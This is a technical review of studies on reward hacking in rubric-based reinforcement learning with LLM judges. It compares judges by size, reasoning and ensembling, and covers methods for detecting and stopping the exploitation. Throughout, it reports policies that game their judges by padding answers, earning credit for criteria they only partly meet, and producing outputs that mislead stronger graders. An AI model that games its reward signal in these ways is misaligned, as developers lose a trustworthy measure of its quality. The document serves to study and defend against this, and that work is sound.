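| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.10 | Reward hacking |

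A developer choosing a judge by agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, which failed, over the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge, which didn't. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained with them were very different.

One likely reason is that the agreement test used 738 examples from the same source as the judges' training data, with responses written by other models. The test is therefore weak evidence of how badly a judge errs on the responses that a policy learns to write.

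Longer reasoning also helped by this measure. Policies trained on the low-effort version of the 8-billion-parameter judge reached high rewards sooner than those trained on the medium-effort version, and hacked the reward more severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, but they were on average weaker than those trained on the high-effort judge. A smaller experiment with pairwise judges showed the same contrast between reasoning and no reasoning, although the pairwise judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge 90.0% of the time.

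However, the policies that achieved these gains had learned to produce outputs that also mislead stronger judges. One of them scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1.

### What the experiment can show

Both kinds of judge seem to have led to reward hacking, but the reference judge could detect it only in policies trained with reasoning-free judges. A reasoning-free judge learns the reference judge's scores but makes many mistakes of its own, and the reference judge gives low scores to policies that exploit them. A distilled reasoning judge also learns the reference judge's way of reasoning, probably including its blind spots. A policy that exploits a shared blind spot gets high scores from both, so the reference judge's high scores don't show that the reasoning judges trained good policies.

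The negative result is better supported, because the reference judge detected reward hacking in every policy trained on a reasoning-free judge, even though it could be misled. The comparison was also fair in one important respect, because all the fine-tuned judges learned from the same reference judge.

But the standard was synthetic, because the reference judge both supplied the training labels and graded the finished policies. The researchers did not measure whether people preferred the responses. The policies had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the Llama policy did much better on Arena-Hard than the other two, so the outcome depends partly on the policy. The researchers did not test larger policies, which might start with better responses or might learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner.

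The runs were also long, and the judges stayed fixed throughout. Many policies improved before they declined, so stopping at the peak would have kept a useful gain. Reasoning-free judges can help for a while on some tasks, as Lee and colleagues' summarisation results showed, but it is risky to keep trusting them as training continues.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* uses grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, so its results can be checked without a synthetic standard. Its judges answered yes or no without reasoning and without seeing the correct answer. The table shows the results for a policy with half a billion parameters that began at 33% accuracy. A wrong answer counts as accepted if it scores above a cut-off that let through 80% of correct answers at the start.

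| Qwen2.5 judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* supports the finding that policies take longer to hack larger judges. In its experiments, the largest judge also limited the damage from hacking but didn't improve the policy. The judge wasn't the only reason, because rewarding this policy for correct answers also brought no detectable gain in 150 steps. For a policy three times as large, rewarding correct answers added 5.4 points, while none of the judges brought a detectable improvement.

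A judge's size only partly explains how often it accepts wrong answers. By the end of training, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters accepted 76% of the small policy's wrong answers and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%, while the Qwen judge of about the same size accepted 47%.

### Comparing five judges and combining two

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second judge would cover weaknesses that a policy could exploit in the first. The study trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and science questions, using the prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each judge saw the whole rubric and returned one overall score with no explanation, and any built-in reasoning was off or set to low effort. Only the judge changed between the single-judge runs.

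The team then tried pairs of judges. The simplest ensemble averages the two scores. A second version gives more weight to the judge that seems more certain. If judge $j$ has an expected score $E_j$ on a scale from 1 to 5, and its score distribution has variance $\text{Var}_j$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{5\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+\text{Var}_j}.$$

Suppose one judge has an expected score of 4 with a variance of 0.2 and the other has 3 with a variance of 1. Their weights are 0.83 and 0.5, so the combined score before the division by 5 is about 3.6, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

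Either version can also drop disputed scores. In the medical runs, if the judges' scores for a response differ by more than 30% of the scale's range (1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), the software replaces that response's reward with the average for the undisputed responses in its group. The response then has an advantage of zero and no direct effect on the policy.

The table shows scores out of 100 on the English part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was both the main grader and one of the training judges, so the team had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade many of the responses.

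| Training judge | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GLM-5.3-Flash as grader |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 30.7 | not reported |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed scores dropped | 34.7 | 32.2 |
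| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 33.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed scores dropped | 36.4 | 35.5 |

Changing only the judge moved the result by 4.3 points, and the ranking didn't follow judge size. Averaging two judges' scores produced a policy that scored between the policies trained with each judge alone, closer to the weaker one. The best ensemble beat every judge used alone under both graders. Dropping disputed scores also seemed to help the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, but under the independent grader that pair scored below DeepSeek alone.

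The judges in the best ensemble cost $4.46 for the run, compared with $18.42 for the larger GPT-4o. The policy trained with GPT-4o as the judge scored 33.5.

#### How much of the gain is chance

To find the best cut-off, the team compared results on a sample of 1,000 prompts. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4 with no scores dropped, 33.0 with a cut-off of 30% of the scale, which dropped 5% of the scores, and 27.3 with a cut-off of 35%, which dropped 2%. Dropping 2% of the scores seems unlikely to lower the result by four points, so results probably vary by several points from one training run to the next. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of prompts but not for this variation, so the differences between judges are less certain than the intervals suggest.

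On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, the team trained five policies with each judge. The best ensemble averaged 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, which is not a significant difference.

#### What the disputes were about

In four later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as judges, about 25% of the responses were dropped because the judges disagreed too much. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.6% of those cases, so most of the disagreements came from it being more lenient. Since uniform leniency makes no difference in GRPO, it would make sense to subtract each judge's group average before measuring disagreement. Liu, Harrington and colleagues did not test this.

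Dropping a score also means ignoring the stricter judge when it is right. In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to a response that contradicted an essential rubric item, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Because the score was dropped, training did not discourage the mistake.

These runs lasted only 100 steps and covered 6,400 responses. They show that an ensemble can improve early training, but not whether it would prevent the decline Liu and colleagues saw in much longer training.

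### Checking the reward against a separate judge

The most useful check for reward hacking is to have a stronger judge score the policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. The training judge's own scores can't reveal the problem, because they keep rising whether or not the policy is reward hacking. The stronger judge scores only a few hundred responses each time, so it can cost far more per response than the training judge.

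In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they checked the policies with a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much. In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, both judges' scores rose at first. The separate judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

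To detect reward hacking, Yang and colleagues look for the point where the two judges' curves diverge, rather than the size of the gap between them. GPT-4o-mini was already 29 points more generous before the decline, which could simply mean that it is a lenient judge, but constant leniency can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues also track the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the separate judge rejects, which helps to show where the extra reward comes from.

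#### Looking only at what the policy has just learned

A lenient judge makes many mistakes before training starts, and these can hide the mistakes that appear during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) therefore examine only newly credited criteria, which the training judge marks as met at one check but did not at the check before, 25 steps earlier. They count a new credit as wrong if three strong judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reject it. If the policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and 39 of those credits are wrong, the exploitation rate is 39%.

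With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly rewarded items that the whole panel judged absent rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They passed multi-part criteria when the response met only some of the parts, credited content that the response merely implied, and accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting multi-part criteria and naming the exact claim required should therefore help with judges of either strength.

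A good training judge may not need to be very large. On responses from the policy before training, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel on 90–91% of criteria, compared with 92% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. However, the researchers did not train a policy with gpt-oss-20b, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it might not work as well in training as the larger model.

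#### Choosing a check that can disagree

A separate judge is useful only if it doesn't share the training judge's mistakes. It should come from a different model family, and it shouldn't be the model that supplied the training judge's labels or reasoning.

The evaluation should also include some comparisons made without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model. Their panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In a sample of these rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain and under 9% to checking facts or penalising unwanted content. Adding more content therefore carried little penalty, and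 even a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would have rewarded it.

### Length, refusals and reading samples

Answer length is the easiest thing to track, and it can change quickly. In *Judging the Judges*, the average answer was 1,610 characters long before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after 100 steps, depending on the judge. Growth is a reason to look at what the policy is adding, though it doesn't prove reward hacking, because some answers need to be longer. Summing criteria can also encourage longer answers. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, a length penalty reduced the average from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the policy's score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts rose slightly, from 29.6 to 31.4.

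Refusals need to be counted separately because a judge with safety instructions may give a polite refusal a good score even when the request was harmless, and an average over all prompts can hide this. A developer can keep a fixed set of plainly harmless prompts and another of harmful ones, and record how often the policy refuses each. A rise in refusals on the harmless set or a fall on the harmful set is a reason to pause the run.

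People should also read some responses at every check. Liu and colleagues discovered what their successful policies were doing by reading outputs that both the training judge and the reference judge had scored highly. The reference judge still missed the problem after they rewrote its instructions several times. It helps to read some of the highest-scoring responses as well as a random sample, because a trick that earns reward will appear first among the high-scoring ones.

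*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives an idea of how often to check for reward hacking. The researchers added a known flaw to a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and recorded the judge's score with and without the bonus. They dated the start of reward hacking to the first step at which the gap between the two scores was large enough and enough of the high-scoring responses used the trick. Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

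The policy tended to adopt tricks sooner if they often appeared in good responses early in training. Once hacking began, use of the trick rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. A developer who checks only every few hundred steps could miss the whole change, so checking every 20 to 50 steps is safer.

#### A signal from the policy itself

Strong judges are expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs none. The policy writes responses to 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The software then calculates how probable the policy finds each response $o$ with the rubric $C$ and without it:

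$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{\text{length of } o}$$

The value is normally negative, since these responses are more natural when the rubric is included. It rises towards zero as the policy learns to write from the prompt $x$ alone what it would have written with the rubric. When the value stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, even if the reward is still increasing.

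In the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop training. The researchers did one run per setting. The measure also can't detect a bad rubric, because it only compares the policy with its own attempt to follow that rubric.

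### Stopping, and updating the judge

When the separate judge's score has clearly fallen over two or three checks, the simplest response is to stop training and return to the checkpoint where the score peaked. This can undo a large drop. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5% near step 200 but averaged 50.4% over steps 400 to 600.

Their own remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every response to a prompt, so the policy can't rely on any one criterion always counting toward the reward. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the late average to 57.4% at no extra cost. This gain is worthwhile, but the result is still ten points below what the developer would have had by stopping on time, so dropout is best used to limit the loss from stopping late. The peak score on the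 monitoring prompts will slightly overstate performance, so the final evaluation should use different prompts.

Stopping limits the policy to what the original judge could teach. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, instead update the judge and continue. They had Qwen3-8B write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for AI alignment experiments. In each case the same model also served as the judge, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. One version of their procedure works as follows:

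1. Train the policy against the judge for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert assess about 100 new responses.
3. If the expert's average score hasn't fallen significantly, continue training.
4. If it has, stop and collect the expert's written feedback on the policy's current responses.
5. Use the feedback to update the judge, then resume training.

They stop promptly because they found it difficult to undo the damage afterwards.

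The simplest way to update the judge is to rewrite its rubric using the feedback. A more thorough way is to fine-tune the judge on the expert's full written assessments, which Ye and Benton did at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps. The table shows what percentage of the possible improvement each method achieved and how many fewer expert assessments it needed. Training directly on the expert's scores counts as 100%.

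| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge, stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| Updated rubric | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, fewer assessments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, more assessments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Updating the rubric helped the weaker model's judge once, but later updates added little. For Haiku, updating the rubric did no better than stopping training at the peak. Fine-tuning was much more effective, but it required many expert assessments. Even the lightest version for stories started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update, which is a lot of work if the expert is a person.

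The content of the feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton trained one judge to predict only the expert's scores, using as many assessments as their most heavily trained judge, and the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. The policy took much longer to exploit judges trained on the written assessments. Training on the expert's comments without the scores worked as well as training on the full assessments, so a human expert may not need to assign numbers.

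#### Measuring whether the judge is still useful

The expert's assessments can also show how well the judge is doing on the policy's current responses. For a small training step of size $\eta$, Ye and Benton estimate the change in the expert's average score as

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{judge}}\big],$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for a response and $A_{\text{judge}}$ is the advantage the response gets from the judge. If the responses that the judge prefers within each group are also the ones the expert prefers, the expert's score should rise.

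Ye and Benton track the correlation between the expert's and the judge's advantages. It fell during training, and faster with judges that were easier to exploit. The correlation is better for comparing similar judges than for deciding when to stop training, because the expert's score sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. A precise estimate also takes about a thousand assessments, ten times as many as their regular check.

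#### The limits of refreshing

Liu and colleagues' complication applies here too. The judges learned to imitate the expert model, which also evaluated the results, so a policy that exploited a weakness in the expert would appear to be doing well. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores, the policy's outputs eventually became repetitive, and they had to choose where to cut the run off. They also ran each method only once or twice.

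The successful judges all wrote out an assessment before scoring. The judge that predicted a score directly is the closest to a small, reasoning-free judge, and updating it restored its accuracy only briefly. Developers using a judge of that kind should expect to update it about every hundred steps or use it only early in training.
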